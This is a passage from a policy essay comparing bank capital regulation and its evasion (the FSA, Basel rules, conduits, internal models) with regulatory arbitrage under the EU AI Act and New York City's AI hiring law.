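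In Turner's account, the mistaken philosophy was a belief that markets correct themselves and that managers are the best judges of their own risks. He added that politicians of all parties had pressed the FSA to keep its regulation light. A regulator could hold this belief whether it wrote principles or detailed rules. The FSA's deference to managers also had some basis in statute, which required it to have regard to their responsibility for their own firms. Black writes that the FSA increasingly cited this provision to explain why it did not interfere in business decisions.

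The principles probably made the FSA's passivity harder to notice, even though they did not cause it. They leave a firm to work out what it must do, so supervisors have to trust its managers to some extent. A supervisor who accepts a manager's assurance may therefore appear to be applying the principles properly, whereas one who never checks whether a bank has met a numerical limit has plainly left a job undone. The FSA's leaders did little to guard against this. Its executive committee discussed principles and rules in general terms, but never considered how far supervisors were relying on firms' managers.

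### A new label and a new way of working

The FSA kept its principles-based approach after Northern Rock failed. In March 2008 its board confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, and Sants defended the approach in a speech to retail firms, as *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reports. He changed course in March 2009, after HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland had also failed, saying that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". That month the FSA also published the Turner Review, its chairman's account of the crisis and proposals for reforming banking regulation.

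The FSA now called itself an "outcomes-focused" regulator. Black compares this to a company recalling a faulty product and relaunching it under a new name. But the FSA's board had already used the phrase the year before, and all eleven principles stayed in the rulebook.

The real change was in how the FSA supervised large banks. Under what it called "intensive supervision", staff would assess managers' decisions and require action when they thought a decision too risky. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), a law firm's summary of Sants's speech, says the FSA planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of that year, an increase of 30%. Turner told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that supervisors were now analysing banks' assets and accounts in detail, collecting far more data on liquidity, and using stress tests much more intensively.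 The FSA also shifted its resources from roughly 60% conduct and 40% prudential work to the reverse. It increased its fines by 53% in 2009–10.

Its vetting of bank executives is a clear example, because the FSA changed its approach while the legal test stayed the same. People in senior posts had to be "fit and proper". The FSA had taken this to mean honest, and left firms to decide whether candidates were competent. From 2001 to 2009 it received about 51,700 applications for posts that needed its approval, looked closely at 616 and refused four, while another 75 applicants withdrew. After the crisis it began to assess competence too. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for the most influential posts and rejected 25. The refusal rates are not comparable, because the earlier figures include many less senior posts. But the figures show how much the effect of a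 broad legal standard depends on what the regulator assesses.

Intensive supervision also had problems. The Treasury Committee welcomed it but observed that toughness was then fashionable, and that the real test would come in the next boom. Andrew Lilico, an economist who gave evidence to the committee, warned of "regulatory badging", in which investors stop making their own checks because they assume the regulator has made them. Turner thought this unlikely in practice. The risk may be greater with AI, because an employer buying an office agent is usually less able to check the product than a large investor is to check a bank.

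The FSA was also slow to hold individuals responsible. Peter Cummings, who ran HBOS's corporate division, was the only executive on the bank's board whom the FSA punished, according to Littleton Chambers' *HBOS report risky business*. In 2012 it fined him £500,000 and banned him from senior banking posts. An independent lawyer, Andrew Green, later concluded that the FSA should have investigated more widely and that its decision-making was materially flawed, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Final Report on the Enforcement Actions Following the Failure of HBOS Published* (2015).

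### Washington Mutual under more detailed rules

The American experience suggests that the FSA's principles were not the main cause of the failures in Britain. American supervision relied more on detailed rules, yet Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion of assets, failed in September 2008. This was the largest bank failure in American history. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that federal examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, but that their agency had not forced it to correct them.

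Much the same happened at HBOS. Supervisors in both countries saw the danger but did not make the bank act, although the Americans had more detailed rules. Black likewise concludes that every major technique of financial regulation failed at least once in the crisis.

The comparison is limited because American examiners also had to judge whether a bank was "safe and sound", a standard as broad as any of the FSA's principles. A few famous failures are also not evidence of how often banks failed under each system. Washington Mutual shows that detailed rules do not protect a bank whose supervisor will not act on what it finds, but not that rules and principles are equally safe.

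### Doubts about the label

Some scholars think the term "principles-based" is too vague to test. Lawrence Cunningham, an American law professor, argued in 2007 that people should stop using it to describe whole legal systems and return to more fundamental questions. Black largely agrees. She argues that every system combines rules and principles, so it is more useful to ask how much it relies on each, how supervisors and firms deal with each other, and who has the final say on what a provision means.

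The term also misleads people who make decisions about regulation. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), law professor Cristie Ford describes a Canadian government panel that asked for views on principles-based regulation. About 88% of the 75 written replies supported it, but many respondents seemed to think it meant abolishing most rules.

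These doubts weaken the claim that principles failed in Britain, but they can also make principles impossible to criticise, because their defenders can always reply that a regulator that failed was not truly principles-based. Anyone who recommends broad duties should therefore say in advance what a regulator needs to make them work.

### Ford's three conditions

Ford draws three conditions from the crisis. Regulators must have enough capacity to stand up to the industry. They must deal with complexity and not assume that every innovation is beneficial. They must also be more diverse and more independent of industry, because regulators who share the firms' outlook tend to make the same mistakes. Ford argues that without active regulators, a system in which firms help decide what the law requires turns into self-regulation.

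For Ford, a regulator with capacity has enough staff and reliable information about the industry, examines it for itself, and is sceptical of what firms say. The FSA fell short on nearly all of this at HBOS. It received many of the bank's internal reports, but had too few experienced staff to question them and accepted reassurance too easily.

Ford's condition on complexity still allows fixed rules. Some requirements, such as how much capital a bank must hold, may work best as simple limits, so that supervisors don't have to argue each case. A rule requiring the office agent to log its selections would be similar, and could supplement the employer's broader duty not to discriminate.

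Ford supported principles-based regulation and had already produced research for the Canadian panel, which recommended a more principles-based approach. She drew her conditions from the crisis, to explain what had gone wrong, so it is unsurprising that they fit the British case well. A better test would be whether regulators that met the conditions before the crisis did better than those that did not.

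The British record cannot show how much the FSA's principles added to the risk before 2008, or whether a sceptical supervisor with the same principles would have prevented the failures. The principles coincided with a long boom, weak international standards, too few supervisors and political pressure for a light touch, and nobody can separate the effects of these factors by studying one country. The period after 2008 is no easier to interpret, because the FSA became more demanding at about the same time as international standards became stricter. The record can still disprove the claim that a broad duty is enough to make firms behave well, because that takes only one clear failure.

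An AI regulator could easily repeat the FSA's mistake with HBOS by asking an employer whether the office agent ranked applicants fairly and accepting the reply that the supplier had tested the system.

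## Bank capital categories and how banks worked around them

HBOS failed even though, as far as investigators have found, it never breached its capital requirements. Those requirements came from the international capital rules, which date from 1988 and are the longest trial of risk categories in finance. Regulators have repeatedly rewritten the rules because banks kept finding ways to take more risk without holding more capital.

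### The 1988 accord

A bank's capital is mostly the money its shareholders have invested and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8 can lose 8 before it owes more than it owns.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, set the first common minimum. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gave international banks until the end of 1992 to reach it. For each asset, the calculation was:

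required capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure

For an ordinary loan, the exposure is the amount lent. The risk weight is a percentage that depends on the category of the asset.

| Risk weight | Typical asset | Capital required for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; lending to governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 0 |
| 20% | Lending to banks from OECD countries | 1.6 |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes | 4 |
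| 100% | Lending to companies | 8 |

National supervisors could also use a 10% weight for some public-sector borrowers.

These categories were easy to check because a supervisor usually only had to know who the borrower was. They were also crude, and the Committee admitted that they rested on "broad-brush judgements". It still preferred them to a gearing ratio, which divides capital by total unweighted assets. It thought weights would make comparisons between countries fairer, make it easier to count promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, and avoid discouraging banks from holding safe assets. If a government bond needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling company, a bank would have a reason to hold fewer bonds, which pay less.

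### Two loans with the same requirement

The same problem remained inside each category. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a stable supermarket chain and 100 to a property developer with heavy debts. Both are companies, so the bank must hold capital of 8 against each loan. The bank's own analysts think 3 would be enough for the supermarket loan and 15 is needed for the developer loan.

The bank must therefore hold more capital against the supermarket loan than it thinks it needs, and less against the developer's loan. If it sells the supermarket loan and lends the money to a second developer, its required capital stays at 16, but its own estimate of the capital it needs rises from 18 to 30. The bank has broken no rule, and its reported capital ratio has not changed.

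More categories would have reduced this problem but not removed it, since any category wide enough to be simple contains some loans safer than others. They would also have created more boundaries, and banks soon learned to exploit the existing ones.

### Credit lines of 364 days

A bank that promises to lend takes a risk before it has lent anything. The accord multiplied the amount promised by a conversion factor and then applied the usual risk weight. The factor was 50% for a credit line with an original term of more than one year and 0% for a shorter one. A two-year line of 100 to a company therefore required capital of 4, while a 364-day line required none.

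The 364-day credit line became a standard banking product, and a bank could offer a customer a new one each year. The Basel Committee had chosen the one-year limit because it thought longer lines were generally riskier. This is partly right, since a bank can refuse to renew a short line when the customer gets into trouble, though the customer can still draw the whole amount before the line expires. A few days' difference in length has almost no effect on that risk, but it determined whether the bank needed any capital for the line.

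### Guarantees to off-balance-sheet vehicles

A much larger gap involved conduits, which are companies that banks set up to hold assets off their own balance sheets. A conduit bought assets such as mortgages, which typically had three to five years to run, and paid for them by borrowing for 30 days or less. Its lenders were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe investments and were willing to lend because the bank guaranteed repayment. In January 2007, HBOS had the largest conduit run by any bank, with $37.9 billion outstanding.

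The capital rules treated two kinds of guarantee differently. Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid the conduit's lenders whatever happened to the assets, so it had to hold as much capital as if it owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash, and most required no capital for it.

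Banks wrote their liquidity guarantees so that they differed little from credit guarantees. A typical contract treated an asset as being in default once its credit rating fell below a certain grade. Ratings usually fall slowly, while the conduit's debts came due within days or weeks, so lenders could nearly always get their money back before the guarantee lapsed. The bank bore almost the same risk as under a credit guarantee, but didn't have to hold the capital that a credit guarantee required.

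American regulators had a chance to close this gap. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed in 2001, the American accounting standards board moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets. But in July 2004 four bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-weighted total. Banks had to hold capital against a liquidity guarantee at only a tenth of the normal rate, or $0.80 for every $100 of company loans. The market for conduits' short-term debt had barely grown since late 2001, but it then doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

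### Why banks set up conduits

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, tested whether banks had used conduits to save capital. They collected reports on all 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. They compared the capital of 126 large American and European banks with the size of their conduits from 2000 to 2006.

Banks with less equity relative to their size had more conduit debt backed by liquidity guarantees. When a bank's ratio of equity to total assets was one standard deviation higher, this debt was lower by about 10% of the bank's equity, or about 40% of the average. No such relationship appeared for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduits, and none of their banks sponsored one.

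In August 2007 many lenders stopped renewing their loans to conduits, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. By the end of 2008, no lender with a liquidity guarantee had lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on conduit assets, assuming the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. If the German bank Sachsen Landesbank had held its conduits' assets on its books, it would have needed 80% more capital than it had. On 17 August it became the first bank to need a rescue.

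The evidence that the risk stayed with the banks is very strong, because the study records who was repaid. The banks' motive is harder to establish. The comparison with credit guarantees is a weaker check than it looks, because debt with those guarantees averaged only 1.8% of a bank's equity, against 25.2% for debt with liquidity guarantees, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a small market. The evidence from Spain and Portugal is also limited, since it covers only two countries.

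The best evidence that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements is that the conduits would have lost money if banks had held full capital against them. If shareholders expect to earn five percentage points more than the bank pays on its short-term debt, holding 8% capital costs 8% × 5%, or 0.4% of the assets each year. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.1% on their conduits, so with full capital they would have lost about 0.3% a year. This estimate is rough, but they would still have lost money if the conduits had earned three times as much.

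### From fixed weights to banks' own models

By then the Basel Committee had decided to replace the 1988 accord. To solve the problem of the two loans, it proposed measuring each borrower's risk separately. It kept a version of the fixed weights as the standard approach, but argued that some sophisticated banks could assess their capital needs more accurately with their own credit ratings. The final framework, Basel II, came out in 2004, and German banks began using it in 2007.

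Under the internal ratings approach, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that probability into a risk weight. For a typical German company loan, with a default probability of 0.38%, a bank needed 5.19 in capital for every 100 it lent without security. If the true probability was 0.49%, it should have held 5.85. Under a more advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

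This gave the supermarket a lower weight than the developer, as the Committee intended. But it also replaced a fixed category with the bank's own assessment, and a bank that reported lower risk needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. A large bank might have more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters in total.

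### One borrower, two German banks

Germany's gradual introduction of the new approach made it possible to test these self-assessments. Banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold.

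*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default probability from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted internal ratings, but they made about half of the loans. For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's required capital. At the typical probability of default, correcting this difference would have raised required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

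The lower estimates were not justified, because in every year companies in the portfolios under the new approach defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. In the portfolios still waiting for approval, predicted default rates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The error was greatest in the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, where banks put the average probability of default at 0.06% but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks held capital equal to 1.9% of these loans and would have needed 6.1% if they had used the actual default rate. Across all the loans under the new approach, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital required for their unsecured part.

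Banks with less capital to spare, which had the most to gain from low estimates, reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. Under the capital formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on the safest loans, where the error was largest.

### Did the banks know?

A bank could underestimate risk without intending to. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk may make the loan, so banks will tend to make the loans whose risk they have underestimated. Supervisors also discouraged banks from overriding an approved model too often, which may have stopped some from correcting estimates they knew were wrong.

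The interest rates that banks charged suggest they knew more than they reported. Banks charged the same company more when its loan was under the new approach, which is hard to explain if they thought the loan was safer. German supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Behn and colleagues did not see them directly either, and could work them out from repayments and company accounts for only a small part of their sample.

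Banks also do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, which supervisors would have noticed. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate hardly changed. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that no supervisor could verify. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and their data could not prove it. The comparison between banks lending to the same company is still good evidence that linking estimates to capital made the estimates less accurate.

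They cite three studies that confirm their findings in other settings. In one, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos compared the risk that different American banks reported on loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Differences between borrowers cannot explain this, but the comparison does not show which bank was right. The German study is better for judging whether estimates were accurate, because it also has data on defaults. In another of the three, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found similar behaviour in banks' trading, where losses exceeded the banks' own risk estimates more often after their capital had fallen.

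This evidence does not prove that Basel II did more harm than good. The 45 German banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, particularly to companies they rated as safe, and some of that lending may have been valuable. But only large banks could afford the new approach, so the capital savings went to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### The leverage ratio and the floor

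After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept both risk weights and internal models but added two limits in the Basel III package. The leverage ratio requires a bank to hold core capital, mainly shareholders' money, equal to at least 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk. The output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard approach.

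The floor would have greatly increased the capital required for the safest-looking German loans. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of 100 to a company without an outside credit rating required capital of 8, so a bank with only such loans would have needed at least 5.8 for every 100 lent under the floor, instead of 1.9. But once a bank reaches the floor, its required capital depends on the fixed weights instead of its models, so it again has a reason to prefer lending to the developer over the supermarket.

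The leverage ratio does not depend on any estimate of risk, so it is harder to evade by misjudging risk, but it does depend on which assets count as the bank's. American banks already had to pass a leverage test before the crisis, and they used accounting rules to keep their conduits out of it. A bank could take a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's "expected loss" to somebody else. Since these assets had rarely defaulted, the expected loss was tiny, by one estimate about 0.1% of the conduit's assets. The bank sold that part and kept the risk of larger losses. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of debt in this way, and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet. The Basel III ratio counts many off-balance-sheet promises, which closes part of this gap.

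### Haldane's case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, wanted to go much further. *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros, points out that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations for its flight. Haldane argued that simple rules can also work better than complicated ones in finance. Banking crises are rare, so there is little relevant history for estimating a model with thousands of parameters, and the model may fit accidents of the past rather than lasting patterns. Complicated rules also give banks more ways to reduce their requirements and make it harder for outsiders to notice. The rules had already grown from 30 pages in the 1988 accord to 616 in Basel III.

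Haldane also pointed to evidence from the crisis. Among about 100 large banks, the simple leverage ratio before the crisis was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived. Acharya and colleagues cite a similar result from Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2010), who found that the leverage ratio better predicted how banks' shares would perform in the crisis. The eurozone debt crisis exposed the same weakness in risk weights. Banks held no capital against government bonds that turned out to be risky, because the bonds had a risk weight of zero.

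The main objection, which the Basel Committee made in 1988, is that a crude measure creates its own incentives. A bank with 900 in government bonds and 100 in company loans needs capital of 8 under the risk weights, but a 3% leverage ratio raises this to 30. The leverage ratio would therefore give this very safe bank a reason to take more risk, because it could swap 275 of its bonds for company loans without needing more capital (8% of 375 is also 30).

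The leverage ratio's predictive record may also overstate its reliability. Many banks before 2008 managed their business to meet the risk-weighted ratio, and most European banks had no leverage requirement. Acharya and colleagues prefer the leverage ratio as a measure of a bank's real position because banks were not aiming at it. Now that banks have to meet it, it may become less informative, as the risk-weighted ratio did.

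Haldane's argument is a convincing reason to distrust finely calculated risk weights that banks help to produce, but a less convincing case for relying on one simple number. Although requiring banks to meet both a risk-weighted ratio and a simple one is untidy, a bank trying to avoid them must get around two rules with different weaknesses.

### The final rules in December 2026

The Basel Committee completed Basel III in 2017, and countries are still implementing it. The EU began applying most of the final package in January 2025. That month, the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed Britain's start to January 2027.

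The United States has not yet finalised its version of the Basel rules. In March 2026 three regulators issued new proposals and withdrew a disputed plan from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). At the beginning of December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Risk weights still affect banks' choices. Wiener argues in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (2026) that the new proposal would improve banks' returns on mortgages and bring them back into a market they had largely left.

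### Categories or the cost of capital?

Any system of categories would have some of these problems. A category treats different things the same way, as with the supermarket and the developer. At its boundary, a trivial change, such as a few days' difference in a contract's length, can remove a whole requirement. The regulated firm also usually knows most about which category it belongs in, and it gains from a favourable classification.

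How far banks went to exploit these weaknesses depended on the cost of capital. Unlike most regulatory burdens, this cost recurs every year and rises with every extra loan, so a method that saves 0.4% on one loan saves 0.4% on a hundred billion dollars of loans. Banks also want to hold less capital because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of their losses to other people. Financial assets are easy to move, too. A bank can transfer a mortgage to a conduit with some paperwork, and the homeowner goes on making the same payments.

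A duty to test a product or keep records costs a firm roughly the same however many customers it has. A large supplier would therefore save much less per customer by avoiding the duty than a bank saves per loan by avoiding capital requirements, although a small supplier might still find the duty expensive.

The German evidence suggests that the size of the saving matters a great deal. Among loans from the best-capitalised quarter of the sample, banks did not underestimate defaults and if anything overestimated them. These banks had the same opportunity as the others to report low risks, but less to gain. How far firms in other fields, including AI, exploit risk categories will therefore probably depend on how much they save by changing category and how much the change costs them.

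## Regulatory arbitrage under AI law

Avoiding stricter rules is often cheaper in AI than in banking, although it usually saves less money too. An AI supplier can sometimes change its product's legal category by editing a manual, whereas a bank that wanted to escape capital requirements had to set up a conduit and find lenders for it.

### What counts as arbitrage

The test for arbitrage is whether the legal category changed while the risk stayed the same.

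Suppose three suppliers each sell an office agent that ranks job applicants, and each wants to avoid the high-risk duties. The first removes the ranking function, which is lawful adaptation because it removes the risk along with the duties. The second keeps the function but calls it "inbox sorting", which is arbitrage if the law accepts the new name. The third changes nothing and ignores the duties, which is a breach.

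If regulators disregard the new name, the second supplier's agent was high-risk all along, and that supplier is in breach too. Most rules against arbitrage work by making it a breach, so they have little effect unless regulators find the suppliers who engage in it.

There is no agreed measure of AI harm, so the practical way to apply the test is to check whether the product still does the same thing to the same people. The test does not depend on motive, because outsiders can rarely prove why a firm reworded a manual. It will therefore catch some firms that changed category for reasons other than avoiding stricter rules.

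### Rewording the purpose

The simplest way to avoid a higher risk tier is to narrow a product's stated purpose without changing its abilities. The European Commission's draft guidelines counter this by requiring providers to exclude high-risk uses consistently in all their materials. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* advises providers to check that the uses they want to exclude are "expressly and unambiguously carved out". This is sound advice for an honest provider, but it would also help one that knows its customers will use the product for an excluded purpose, such as ranking applicants.

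There is some evidence that firms already engage in regulatory arbitrage under the EU AI Act. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Some interviewees described firms that present their products to seem less exposed to the Act, stressing distinctions it does not recognise and delaying a definite classification. Others described companies that avoid high-risk systems even when they lose business as a result, which is adaptation rather than arbitrage. The interviews show that both responses exist, but not how common either is.

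### Calling the work preparatory

A provider can also admit that its system works in a listed area but claim the Article 6(3) exemption for preparatory tasks. Friedl and Gasiola (2024) predicted in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that companies would fight hard for a broad reading of "preparatory". They also noted that even preparatory work can strongly influence a decision because people tend to defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias. For example, if an agent summarises forty CVs and the manager reads only the summaries, the agent has done much of the selecting.

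The Act's main defences against evasion are the ban on exempting systems that profile people and the duty to register exempt systems. Under the draft guidelines, providers must also explain in their written assessment why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone. Friedl and Gasiola considered registration a real improvement, because under earlier drafts of the Act authorities would have had little chance of noticing evasion. They still doubted that authorities would have the staff to investigate, and would have preferred providers to apply for a waiver.

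These defences should work fairly well in recruitment, where a useful assessment of an applicant is nearly always profiling. They are weaker where a system analyses documents. For example, a tool that summarises case law for a judge may influence a judgment without profiling anybody. One civil society interviewee, speaking about AI in the courts, told Hacker and colleagues that the unclear boundary sounded like "a loophole to opt out". We do not yet know how far providers will stretch the exemption, since the rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

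### Splitting one decision among several agents

A supplier could split the ranking of job applicants among three agents. One extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description, and a third offers interview slots to the closest matches. Each seems to do a narrow task, but together they treat applicants as a single ranking agent would.

As Jones Day notes, the draft guidelines counter this by assessing linked systems as one. The approach works well if one supplier sells all three agents. If three suppliers sell one each, every supplier can describe its own part truthfully, and the employer that connects them may not realise what it has assembled. There is no good evidence yet that suppliers split systems to avoid the Act. Such evidence would be hard to find, because engineers also have ordinary reasons to build software in separate parts.

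### Staying under a compute threshold

A laboratory can avoid the Act's presumption of systemic risk by keeping a model's training below 10^25 operations. This reduces the risk if the resulting model is weaker, but a laboratory that reaches the same capability with less computation also avoids the presumption, even though its model may be just as dangerous.

The Commission can respond by designating the model individually. Friedl and Gasiola note that it must also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

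A second threshold applies to firms that modify another firm's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a firm generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a firm could use 1.9 × 10^25 to modify it and stay under the limit of 2 × 10^25, although a new model trained with that much computation would be presumed to have systemic risk.

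A firm may have an honest reason to stay below the threshold. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that only the original provider can fulfil some of the duties that apply above it, such as having a copyright compliance strategy. The interviews contain more evidence of confusion about this threshold than of avoidance. One legal software company did not know at what point adapting a model for each country would create a new model and end its transition period.

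### Releasing early

The high-risk rules mostly exempt systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. An agent that goes on sale on 1 December 2027 can therefore avoid duties that an identical agent released two days later must meet. If the supplier chose the earlier date for that reason, this is pure regulatory arbitrage.

The exception for significant changes limits the advantage, because suppliers update AI products often. It also gives suppliers a reason to describe a large update as a small one, or to postpone an improvement that would make the product safer. Hacker and colleagues found that firms delayed their preparations until supervisors were in place. This is different from hurrying products to market, and it is not a breach before the rules apply.

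### New York employers that decide whether the law covers them

The best evidence on self-classification comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools must have them independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on similar applicants and have different duties, for example if one gives the score the most weight and the other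 says it gives more weight to experience.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers also contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

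One firm said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This was lawful adaptation, since the software no longer affected the applicants the law protects. For most of the other firms, an outsider cannot tell adaptation, arbitrage and breach apart, because an employer without a published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, or might be breaking the law. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". The study's low counts therefore do not measure evasion. Its sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

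Interviews suggest that some employers relied on a convenient description of their own hiring. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) that several clients of one auditor dropped their audits after the city changed a definition that April, explaining that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Employers decided for themselves whether the new definition covered their tools, and they did not have to change how they hired to fall outside it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the definition had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

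The boundary is unclear even to lawyers. If a tool discards hundreds of applications and leaves thirty for a manager to read, the employer can say that a person made the choice. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted by Fleischer-Black, thought such an employer might still be covered, because the tool alone had rejected the other applicants.

### What the Comptroller found in 2025

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication.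 (Their firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the problems are mostly possible breaches by firms that acted as if the law covered them. Firms that had classified themselves as outside the law had no audit to review.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because the department relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

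*Null Compliance* recommends that the law's coverage depend on a system's purpose, not on how an employer says it uses the results. The EU's AI Act already comes close to this. A supplier that sells a tool for ranking applicants cannot avoid the high-risk tier by pointing out that a manager makes the final decision. New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against letting users judge how much a tool matters to their decisions, but weaker evidence against tiers based on purpose.

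### Do experts agree on the category?

Self-classification would cause problems even if every firm were honest, because people can disagree about where a system belongs. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) had five experts classify two open-source systems under the AI Act. All five put a hiring tool in the high-risk tier. The other system's classification depended on the rule about biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by bodily or behavioural characteristics. Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought it was banned and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documents contained too little to support applying the rule.

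Two systems are too few to estimate how often experts disagree. But the result is consistent with *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how to guide practitioners through classification, which describes applying the rules as "far from straightforward".

Software can sort AI systems into risk tiers reasonably well when their descriptions are clear. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system that looks up relevant legal text before answering. It identified 88% of the high-risk cases, and 82% of the cases it labelled high-risk were in fact high-risk. But the researchers had generated the cases, and each one stated the system's intended use. In practice, a supplier trying to avoid the high-risk tier would choose how to describe that use.

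When experts disagree about a system's risk tier, a firm can choose the most favourable opinion it can defend. The small expert study gives only limited support to this concern, since none of the five experts placed either system below the high-risk tier. The study shows more clearly that poor documentation makes classification harder, which could benefit a supplier that wants the classification to remain unsettled.

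### Moving an outcome duty elsewhere

Renaming a product does not help a firm escape an outcome duty, because the duty does not depend on a list of uses. But the firm can still try to change who owes the duty, where it applies or how the result is measured.

If the duty covered only decisions made in Ireland, an employer in Dublin could avoid it by having a sister company abroad rank its applicants, and the same people would still lose interviews. Banks did something similar when they moved assets into conduits. Lawmakers can prevent this kind of avoidance by tying the duty to the people affected. Similarly, the AI Act's duties can apply to firms outside the EU when their systems' output is used inside it.

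A city has less power than a larger jurisdiction to regulate firms based elsewhere. New York's Local Law 144 places duties on employers but not on the firms that build automated employment decision tools, mainly because few of those firms are likely to be based in the city, according to Groves and colleagues. A supplier outside the city can therefore sell a biased tool without having any duties under the law, while the employer may be unable to get the data it needs to test the tool.

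Moving work to an unsupervised company best helps a firm avoid a duty when that duty binds only one industry. A bank might pass an activity to a technology company that the financial supervisor does not oversee. Equality law is harder to avoid this way because it generally covers employers in every industry.

### Passing responsibility on by contract

A supplier's contract may make the customer responsible for whatever an agent does. This is arbitrage only if the law lets the contract decide who owes the duty. If an employer owes applicants a duty not to discriminate, a supplier's promise to cover the employer's losses changes who pays, but the employer still owes the duty.

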